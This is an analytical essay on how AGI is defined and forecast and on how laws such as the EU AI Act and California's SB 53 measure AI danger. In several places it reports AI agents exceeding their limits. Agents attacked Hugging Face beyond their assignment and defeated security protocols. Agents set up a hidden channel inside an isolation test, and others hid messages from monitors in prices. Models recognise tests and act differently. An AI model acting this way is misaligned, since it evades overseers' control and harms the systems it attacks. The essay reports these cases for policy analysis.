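A panel of experts and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) gave much later dates in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists.

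The table compares these forecasts with others. The row for 2030 comes from an online survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The date for the forecasting group Sentinel comes from Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), a news report in Defense One.

| Event | Test | Date | Risk it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company prefers AI alone to the best human researchers without AI | Likely 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Intelligence explosion |
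| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Loss of control; loss of office jobs |
| Superhuman AI (Sentinel) | Depends on what "superhuman" covers | About 2028; previously 2031 | Loss of control, if it covers planning and hacking |
| High-level machine intelligence (online survey) | Better than people at every cognitive task | Median 2030 | Loss of control; loss of office jobs |
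| AGI (expert panel) | Panel agrees that AI beats most professionals at office work | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 | Loss of office jobs |
| High-level machine intelligence (2023 survey) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | Loss of nearly all jobs |
| Full automation of labour (2023 survey) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 | Loss of nearly all jobs |

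Two of the events have the same name, "high-level machine intelligence", but only the 2023 version includes physical tasks such as wiring a house. This difference could explain some of the 17 years between their forecast dates, and so could differences in who answered and when.

The panel's median date of 2050 needs a further correction because it is conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%. That is halfway between 50%, which the experts expected by 2050, and 75%, which they expected by 2065, so the unconditional median would be around 2057. This is approximate because it combines the median answers to separate questions.

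Definitions can't explain why the AI Futures Project's dates are so much earlier than the panel's. An AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would also beat a professional at the 90th percentile, so the project's event is harder to reach, yet its date is earlier. The panel's requirements about cost, commercial release and majority agreement could add a few years, but hardly two decades. The forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and the panel answered six months earlier, before METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues give that estimate as their biggest single reason for changing their forecast.

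The project's own revisions are the same kind of change of mind. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives mid-2028 as Daniel Kokotajlo's median date, as of April, for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By November, he and his colleagues thought that in 2027 AI would probably replace the researchers as well.

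Both groups have made forecasting errors. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. It found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. The AI Futures Project at first overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they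 later raised to 75%. Their forecasts were later too slow, and in August 2026 even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's report.

These records are a reason to distrust the panel's forecast of 2050, but they mostly cover forecasts of test scores a year or two ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself.

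Public forecasting sites have to write a rule for when a question is resolved. One long-running question on Metaculus requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and reach set scores on general knowledge and programming. Such a rule leaves less room for argument than the word "AGI". But an AI that ran a company's research and broke into banks would not resolve the question if it could not also assemble the model car.

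### Claims that AGI has arrived

Some researchers think AGI already exists and is no longer something to forecast. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a comment in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They started from the common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can.

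In an article for their university, Johnson describes three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation; expert work, such as winning olympiad medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discovery. According to the article, leading models have reached the first two tiers, and requiring the third would exclude nearly all people. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real humans.

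In the Daily Nous discussion *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, philosophers raised several objections to the comment. Daniel Story noted that the definition seems to shift. It begins with what people can do, but when critics mention controlling a body, Chen and colleagues call that standard biased towards humans. Anyone who starts with the human standard has to keep it or explain which human abilities count.

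Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour. In principle, an enormous look-up table could contain a good reply to everything anyone might type. It would pass any typed test, but he thinks no one would call it intelligent. This is a strong objection to a purely behavioural definition, but it doesn't change the danger, because attack code would work equally well whether it came from a look-up table or a genius.

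Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that we infer intelligence from other people's behaviour because we have no better explanation for it, whereas we already know that language models work by predicting tokens, and this is enough to explain what they do. But token prediction describes what training rewards, which doesn't explain how a model solves a new problem. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, and that doesn't explain how anyone does algebra.

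Will Conner's objection bears more directly on risk. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals and pursuing them flexibly. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi could be intelligent even if it answered only when asked. An oracle that only answers can't seize power by itself. But developers now give models tools and leave them running for days. The agents that attacked Hugging Face show that a system can go far beyond its assignment after a person has started it.

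A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) asked which thing would be intelligent, since nothing in nature separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, or one conversation with a model from another. People draw these lines by convention, but forecasters often don't state which convention they use, even though a model alone, the same model with a good harness, and a thousand copies of it sharing a message board can have very different abilities.

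In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining "AGI". They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which high scores don't establish. Some of their evidence is now dated. They played down AI's work in mathematics because it then consisted of isolated and often obscure problems, and because models mostly recombined known techniques. Their doubts about reliability have held up better, as GPT-6.2 Astra's week of fruitless work on Theo Browne's program suggests.

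The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) answers that human-level intelligence is a mixture of abilities, so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. That seems right, and it means the label is of little use in estimating risk. If someone had predicted that AGI would bring disaster within a year, accepting Chen and colleagues' definition wouldn't refute the prediction unless that person meant the same thing by "AGI".

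### A score out of ten abilities

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and many colleagues proposed a more exact standard in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure it, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's test results correlate. They give equal weight to ten broad abilities from the model, including knowledge, mathematics, working memory, vision and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 about 57%.

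The breakdown of GPT-5's score is more useful than the total. The model did well on knowledge and mathematics but scored close to zero on storing new long-term memories. This helps explain why Chen and colleagues could say that AGI had arrived when Hendrycks and colleagues had recently put a leading model little more than halfway there. Someone who uses a model for an hour sees its broad expert ability, while the missing memory becomes clear to an employer who wants it to learn a job over six months.

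As with other indexes, different weights would give a different total. A system with full marks for nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, but it might still be very bad at running a project. The same system might have every ability it needed for a two-day cyberattack. The list is also based on differences between people, and a machine's abilities may not divide naturally into the same ten.

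### Moving goalposts and mending tests

People who deny that AGI has arrived are often accused of changing the criteria for it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that we redefine "real" intelligence whenever a machine meets the existing definition. People treated skill at chess as a sign of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then it seemed like mere calculation.

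Changing a test is legitimate when someone can show that a system passes it without having the ability it was meant to measure. Deep Blue played better chess than anyone but could do nothing else, which showed that chess was a bad test of general ability. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that some judges took for a person because of its conversational tricks and their own gullibility. Its success was a good reason to make the conversations longer and use better judges.

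A critic moves the goalposts by rejecting a test only because a machine has passed it, or by replacing it with one that most people would fail. Chen and colleagues reasonably object to demands for perfect reliability, which no human expert meets. Critics can guard against moving the goalposts by stating beforehand what a pass would show and by trying the new test on people.

A correction can also favour the machine, as when ARC Prize's adapted set-up let models keep their earlier reasoning. Replacing a test doesn't make a failed prediction about it correct. Someone who said no computer would ever hold a convincing conversation was wrong, even if doing so turns out to show little about intelligence.

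Sometimes money depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Some of Microsoft's rights under a contract with OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In October 2025 the two companies revised that contract and agreed that an expert panel would check any announcement that OpenAI had done so. The panel would have to decide what counts as "most" work, and whether a system outperforms people if it can do a job that no employer has yet given it.

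### Code written and software released

How well an AI does a task can be a poor guide to its effect on the economy. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?". Downloads didn't rise to match.

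Writing code faster moves the bottleneck to other stages, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing the code, and persuading customers to use it. Some of the extra code may also have gone into improving existing products, which a count of releases would miss.

"AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review" (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, doubled per developer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against the idea that AI just produces more bad code. But pull requests are an early stage of the work, and developers ordered to double their output might split one large change into two small ones. The study is therefore consistent with the smaller gain in releases.

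Benchmark scores are a poor guide to economic effects, which can be larger as well as smaller than the scores suggest. In the AI Futures Project's review of forecasts for 2025, the typical forecaster was about right on benchmark scores but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow.

### Ability alone, or ability and adoption

Whether this gap is reassuring depends on the risk. A cyberattack needs one capable system, access to a network and someone or something to start it. It can happen even if most companies still use AI only to summarise meetings. Productivity statistics didn't have to change before GLM 5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox. Helping someone make a pathogen also takes only one system, though a person must still do the laboratory work.

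Job losses depend on adoption. Thousands of employers have to buy the systems, reorganise the work and accept the legal responsibility, so the 30% rise in releases is a better guide to job losses than the 180% rise in activity. Gradual disempowerment requires adoption on an even larger scale, because governments must come to depend on AI more than on their citizens.

An intelligence explosion lies in between, because it requires AI companies to adopt AI for their own research, which they are already doing, but doesn't require hospitals or law firms to change anything. Loss of control could begin with a model that nobody outside the company that built it has used. The expert panel's definition of AGI excludes such a model because it covers only commercially available systems. The definition is therefore suitable for forecasting the job market but not for warning of loss of control.

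### Writing a forecast that survives a dispute over words

A forecast should describe an event clearly enough that people who define "intelligence" differently would agree on whether it had happened. One way to test a draft is to delete words such as "AGI" and "superhuman" and check whether what remains is still a prediction.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* works out a version of Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 that is precise enough to prove true or false, then gives it a probability of about 6%. Without a precise version, Anthropic and its critics could both have claimed to be right. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) also uses concrete events, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a rule about who is liable for purchases by AI agents.

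Someone worried about attacks on power grids could replace the forecast "AGI will arrive by 2028" with: "By 31 December 2028, a government testing institute will report that an AI system broke into a realistic copy of a power company's network in at least five of ten attempts. Each attempt will start from one written instruction, cost less than $10,000 and involve no further human help." This specifies the task, the conditions, the deadline and the judge, so two people could bet on it even if one thinks AGI arrived in February 2026 and the other thinks it is fifty years away.

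The forecast should also state what happens if the institute never runs the test, since otherwise the missing result would look like evidence that the AI lacks the ability. If the worry is about jobs, the forecaster needs to predict a different event, such as a 20% fall in the number of employed accountants. If the forecast assumes that companies won't deliberately slow down, as the AI Futures Project's does, it should state that too.

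A forecast of this kind also doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes that a graph of intelligence growing over time makes sense only if one scale can rank all minds. We can check whether the break-in happens in five of the ten attempts without placing the system on such a scale.

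## What rules for advanced AI should measure

Lawmakers have to decide in advance which systems a rule will cover, so they need something to measure, such as the computing power behind a model, the size of the company that built it, the model's abilities, or what people use it for. Their choice of measure acts as a definition of what is dangerous. For example, a rule that covers every model above a certain size uses size as the sign of danger, even if the word "intelligence" doesn't appear in it.

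### Training compute

Several of the best-known rules use training compute, the number of operations, such as multiplications, that computers carry out while training a model. Training takes roughly six operations per weight in the network for each token of text. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, operations.

This model would be just above the compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents, in addition to the lighter duties for smaller general-purpose models. These duties began in August 2025. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones "recorded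 in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", so compute is only a stand-in for capability. A developer can argue that its model doesn't meet this definition, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold after considering its benchmark results, autonomy, tools and number of users.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a higher threshold. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the law firm Davis Polk, SB 53 was the first US legislation to use compute as a proxy for a model's sophistication and therefore its risk. The total includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications". A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations to pretrain and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would cross the threshold,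 although neither stage would alone. Neither law counts the computing power used to run a finished model, even though reasoning models do better with more of it.

### The size of the developer

SB 53 also applies a revenue test to companies. HSF Kramer's *California passes broad safety and transparency law for frontier AI developers* (2025) explains that every developer of a frontier model has transparency duties and must protect whistleblowers. Only "large" frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, have the further duties on safety and risk analysis.

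New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

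Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford an audit, but it doesn't measure danger well. A new company could raise billions of dollars, train a very powerful model and sell nothing, perhaps because it wanted to keep the model for its own research. It would then escape, during the period when an intelligence explosion might begin, the heavier duties that the California Legislature's *SB 53* places on large developers. Those duties include sending the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

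State-appointed experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. The report favoured thresholds based on compute over general tests of company size, but advised lawmakers to combine compute with other measures. The same year, the policy researchers Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating developers according to how much they spend on AI research. This would cover a company even if it had no sales, and would apply to everything it builds, including its smaller models.

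### Most Claude models fall below California's line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He said they include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", as a reader quotes him in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He also said the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. SB 53 counts the same stages, so the law doesn't treat these models as frontier models.

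Some models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of training compute on LessWrong, says Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations, and he thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer if even one of its models crosses that threshold, but some duties, such as publishing a report when a model is released, apply only to models above it.

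According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish thinks compute tracks the pace of progress less closely than people expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He also concludes that if AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, capabilities could improve faster without much larger training runs. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of each training run.

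Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. A fixed compute threshold will therefore miss a growing number of small, dangerous models and cover a growing number of large, ordinary ones.

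McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, considers the veto a mistake. Lowering the compute threshold may not be enough to cover such attacks, because SB 53 counts losing control of a frontier model as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury.

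Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most companies because he believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. The lower threshold is a clear improvement on 10^26, but it will need replacing within a few years if algorithms keep improving as in the example above.

### Why lawmakers still use compute

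From 2027, California has to review SB 53's definitions every year. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists aims for the review: people should be able to tell early whether the law covers a model, the method for deciding this should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the result.

Training compute does well on the first two aims. A developer can estimate it with a one-line calculation before training starts, when there is no model to test. But outsiders often can't check the figure, because companies keep it secret from competitors. According to Our World in Data, about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for GPT-6 Astra. Companies' plans are also hard to interpret. In a note added to a blog post, Willison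 (2025) wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model, but that its future models would be much bigger. They may well be, but most of this year's models are still below 10^26 operations.

The McCandlish disclosure is also a problem for international agreements. Some proposals would have countries monitor all large computing centres, since a secret project would need one to train a dangerous model. backslashN worries that capable models now need so little compute that a project could escape notice. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods are three times as efficient, so a secret project would still need about 10^26 to match it. Further improvements in efficiency would lower that figure and make a secret project harder to detect.

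Compute is therefore most useful as a filter. Regulators can use it to decide which models to examine before anyone knows what the models can do, and then base the stricter duties on test results. This works only if regulators can also examine models below the compute threshold, as the European Commission can.

### Capability thresholds

AI companies already have rules of this second kind in their safety frameworks, which commit them to certain precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a "High" threshold for biology, which a model reached if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then had to have safeguards in place before releasing the model. Google DeepMind's framework has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels.

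These thresholds are much more directly related to the harm than compute is, and they cover small models as readily as large ones. But a developer can apply them only once a model is at least partly trained, and the result depends on how well the developer tests it. Changing the software around a model can greatly raise its score, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

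The companies also decide where the thresholds lie and whether a model has reached them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but each developer still chooses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, so one with vague thresholds has less to comply with than one with precise thresholds. In November 2026, California's government recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations will have no legal force unless lawmakers adopt them.

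### Measuring how far AI builds AI

One of California's recommendations would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model being able to "design its own successor without human input." METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the company had found no fully autonomous AI research. If the cap applied only to research without any human input, it would not cover this acceleration. A company could also avoid the cap by having one employee approve each step.

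A cap on the pace of progress, or on the share of research that AI leads, would apply earlier but is harder to measure. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company observes or expects the acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. An outside regulator would have found it hard to reach the same conclusion. METR had inside access, but both it and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. A law could give regulators access to the same evidence without making them publish it.

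Anthropic suggests that developers report how well people oversee the actions of AI agents and how the company divides its computing power, alongside AI's share of research. Oversight is the more relevant of the two to the governor's proposal. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A lack of oversight is different from a lack of human input, since a person might provide input by choosing the research topic but not know what ten thousand agents are doing to investigate it.

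### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing so. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

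This definition is close to Bostrom's and expresses well what the signatories fear. It would be difficult to enforce as a law, because nobody can confirm that a system outperforms everyone at nearly everything until the system exists, and by then the ban has failed. Like some definitions of AGI, it could also exclude a dangerous model because the model was mediocre at harmless tasks such as writing jokes.

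A defender can reply that the statement sets a goal and that lawmakers would draft the details. Laws often ban a result and regulate the steps that lead to it, as when a country bans nuclear weapons and inspects factories that enrich uranium. But choosing which steps to regulate raises the same disagreements. The ban could be based on compute, the limits on prediction that Pachocki proposed, tests of particular abilities, or the automation of research, and each basis would stop different projects.

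### Rules by capability and rules by use

Oldenburg and colleagues expect intelligence realists to favour rules based on a system's general capability, and pluralists to favour rules for each area of use. The EU's AI Act contains both. It sets rules for general-purpose models, bans some uses, such as social scoring, and lists others as high-risk, including selecting job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Companies that sell systems for high-risk uses have to manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

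A simple program that ranks job applicants by a few facts about them could be high-risk under the Act even though it can do nothing else. Helping people write poems is not a high-risk use, but the developer of a leading model used only for that still has duties because of what the model could do elsewhere.

Rules based on how a system is used suit harms that depend on the setting. Whether a hiring program is unfair depends on the applicants, the job and what the employer does with the ranking, so a general test of the model would reveal little about its fairness. But these rules work badly when a system acts outside the setting people chose for it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and nobody had deployed them in a high-risk area. The AI Act also generally does not apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market.

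Capability rules have the opposite weakness. A developer could sell a model that passes every test for dangerous biology and hacking but turns down qualified applicants because of their surnames. Each kind of rule covers harms the other misses, and lawmakers can see this without settling the dispute between realists and pluralists.

### Rules for groups of agents

Both kinds of rule usually apply to one model or system at a time. California's government has recognised that this may not be enough. Its *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions AI agents that worked "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat security protocols, but this passage only explains why the governor issued the order and creates no duty for anyone who runs a group of agents.

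Adding up compute would not fix the problem. Suppose someone runs a thousand copies of a model with 30 billion weights. The copies share one training run, which would take about 1.8 × 10^24 operations with 10 trillion tokens. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. If every copy produces 50 tokens a second nonstop for a year, the group uses about 10^23 operations, or a thousandth of California's threshold. The group's power comes from how the copies divide work and what they have access to, and training compute doesn't measure either.

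Tomašev and colleagues think general intelligence may first appear as a patchwork of such agents. They propose four layers of protection: the design of the markets where agents trade, safety standards for individual agents, monitoring and oversight, and legal regulation.

The market would be a controlled environment, separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information only through approved channels, and a person would check code, payments and messages before they affected anything outside. Each agent would have an identity it could not forge, tied to a legally responsible owner, and a reputation that other agents could consult. This is meant to deal with the "problem of many hands", in which so many agents contribute to a harm that nobody can tell who is responsible. Limits on interaction would include automatic pauses, like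 those that stop trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. Overseers would watch for signs that a group of agents had gained abilities that no member had alone.

Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any single layer to be enough. If each of the four layers stops 80% of harmful actions, 0.16% get past all of them when the layers fail independently, and 20% when they all fail in the same cases. Independent failures would be hard to achieve if the agents, the monitors and the auditors' software all ran on copies of the same model.

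*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) builds on this proposal with a "governance graph" that specifies who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how people record and review the evidence. The graph is meant to make obeying the rules the agent's best option, whatever its goals are. For example, if two pricing agents would gain $100 by secretly keeping prices high, and monitors catch a quarter of such deals, the fine must be more than $400 to make the deal unprofitable on average.

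#### Cost and enforcement

Having people check the agents' actions is the most obvious expense. If a thousand agents each take 100 actions a day that affect the outside world, and each check takes a minute, a company would need about 208 people checking for eight hours a day. A company that replaced its staff with agents to save money would be reluctant to hire them. It could check only payments above a certain amount or a random sample, but then most actions would go ahead unchecked.

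Enforcement is a harder problem. A fine deters an agent only if the agent or its owner has something to lose and monitors can notice the offence. Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking prices or product descriptions. OpenAI's agents set up their own channel inside a test meant to isolate them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run a group of agents on private computers without joining a regulated market.

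Supporters can answer that banks, cloud companies and large websites could refuse any agent without a registered owner. This would make fraud and unauthorised purchases harder. It would do less against agents that break into systems, because they bypass the check. Companies would still need secure computers and people who can shut those agents down.

### Who chooses the definition

Every threshold so far reflects somebody's view of which dangers matter. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that this can't be avoided, because "intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone cruel, for instance, describes what they do and condemns it. Similarly, calling behaviour intelligent partly means approving of it, so anyone who defines the word has to decide which behaviour is worth having. The paper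 concludes that, because people's values differ, this decision is political and social, though companies often present it as technical.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give examples of how much a definition can leave out. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which implies that other work matters less, including difficult unpaid work such as looking after a parent at home. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a physical test, in which a machine has to enter an average American home and make coffee. Another well-known framework, *Levels of AGI*, excludes physical tasks without explaining why, although they are no harder to test than others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people affected to take part in such choices. They object to leaving them to a few companies, but don't regard the choices themselves as errors.

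The argument applies to "danger" at least as well as to "intelligence". SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. No experiment could show that 50 is the right number, and the definition excludes a million lost jobs or harm that builds up over many small incidents.

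Once people have decided which harm they want to prevent, evidence rather than a vote should determine which measure predicts it best. If a legislature wants to prevent attacks on the power grid, for example, testing a model on a realistic copy of a power company's network gives better evidence of the danger than the model's training compute does, and training compute is probably better evidence than the developer's revenue.

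Politics still affects which evidence exists. Developers pay for many of the tests, so they have studied some dangers much more than others. Many tests cover hacking and virology, but hardly any measure whether a government is losing its reasons to listen to citizens. Lawmakers who rely on the available tests may prioritize the dangers that companies chose to study. Public funding for neglected tests would help, whichever definition of intelligence the public prefers.

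### Four cases

To compare the rules, imagine four cases:

- A company with $10 billion in revenue trains a very large model with 5 × 10^26 operations.
- The same company trains a smaller model with 3 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. It is excellent at hacking.
- A criminal group runs a thousand copies of the modest 30-billion-weight model, which work together.
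- A furniture maker buys AI from a supplier and lets it hire staff, set prices, choose suppliers and decide which factories to close.

| Rule | Very large model | Smaller model, heavy reinforcement learning | Thousand modest agents | Company that AI mostly runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold (10^25) | Covers it | Covers it | Misses them, unless the Commission designates the model | Covers the supplier's model if it is large enough, but not the company's dependence on it |
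| California's threshold (10^26, with further duties above $500 million) | Covers it fully | Misses it | Misses them | Misses the company |
| Developers' capability thresholds | Cover it if tests find a dangerous ability | Cover it if tests find the hacking ability | Miss the group if developers test one agent at a time | Miss the company |
| Proposed ban on superintelligence | Covers it only if it outperforms everyone at nearly everything | Probably misses it | Unclear whether a group would count | Misses the company |
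| EU rules by use | Cover it only in listed uses | Miss hacking by the model | Miss the group's attacks | Cover hiring and dismissal, but not prices or suppliers |
| Proposed cap on self-improvement | Covers it only if it can design its successor without people | Same | Same | Misses the company |
| Proposed rules for agent markets | Cover it only when it acts in such a market | Same | Cover them only if they join | Cover its agents' dealings, but not its dependence on them |

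McCandlish's disclosure makes the smaller model a realistic case. Its training used 60% as many operations as California's threshold. If the company increased the reinforcement learning to 8 × 10^25 operations, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would apply. A limit on pretraining loss alone would not cover the reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) also points out this weakness in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

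Ordinary criminal law covers the thousand agents, because hacking is illegal whatever the tools. But it applies mainly after the harm, and police have to find the group. Before then, the company that rents out the computers may be best placed to intervene, because it can see that one customer is running a thousand agents that message each other.

The furniture maker is the hardest case to write a rule for. Under the EU's rules, the company would have to assign people to oversee the hiring system. But if one manager has to approve 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day, each gets less than a minute. A better measure would be how often managers overrule the system, or whether the company could operate for a week without it.

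This company threatens nobody on its own, but the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe would arise if most companies and government departments did the same. Governments can't detect that with rules that apply to one model, one developer or one use. They would need figures for the whole economy, such as the share of tax revenue that still comes from wages.
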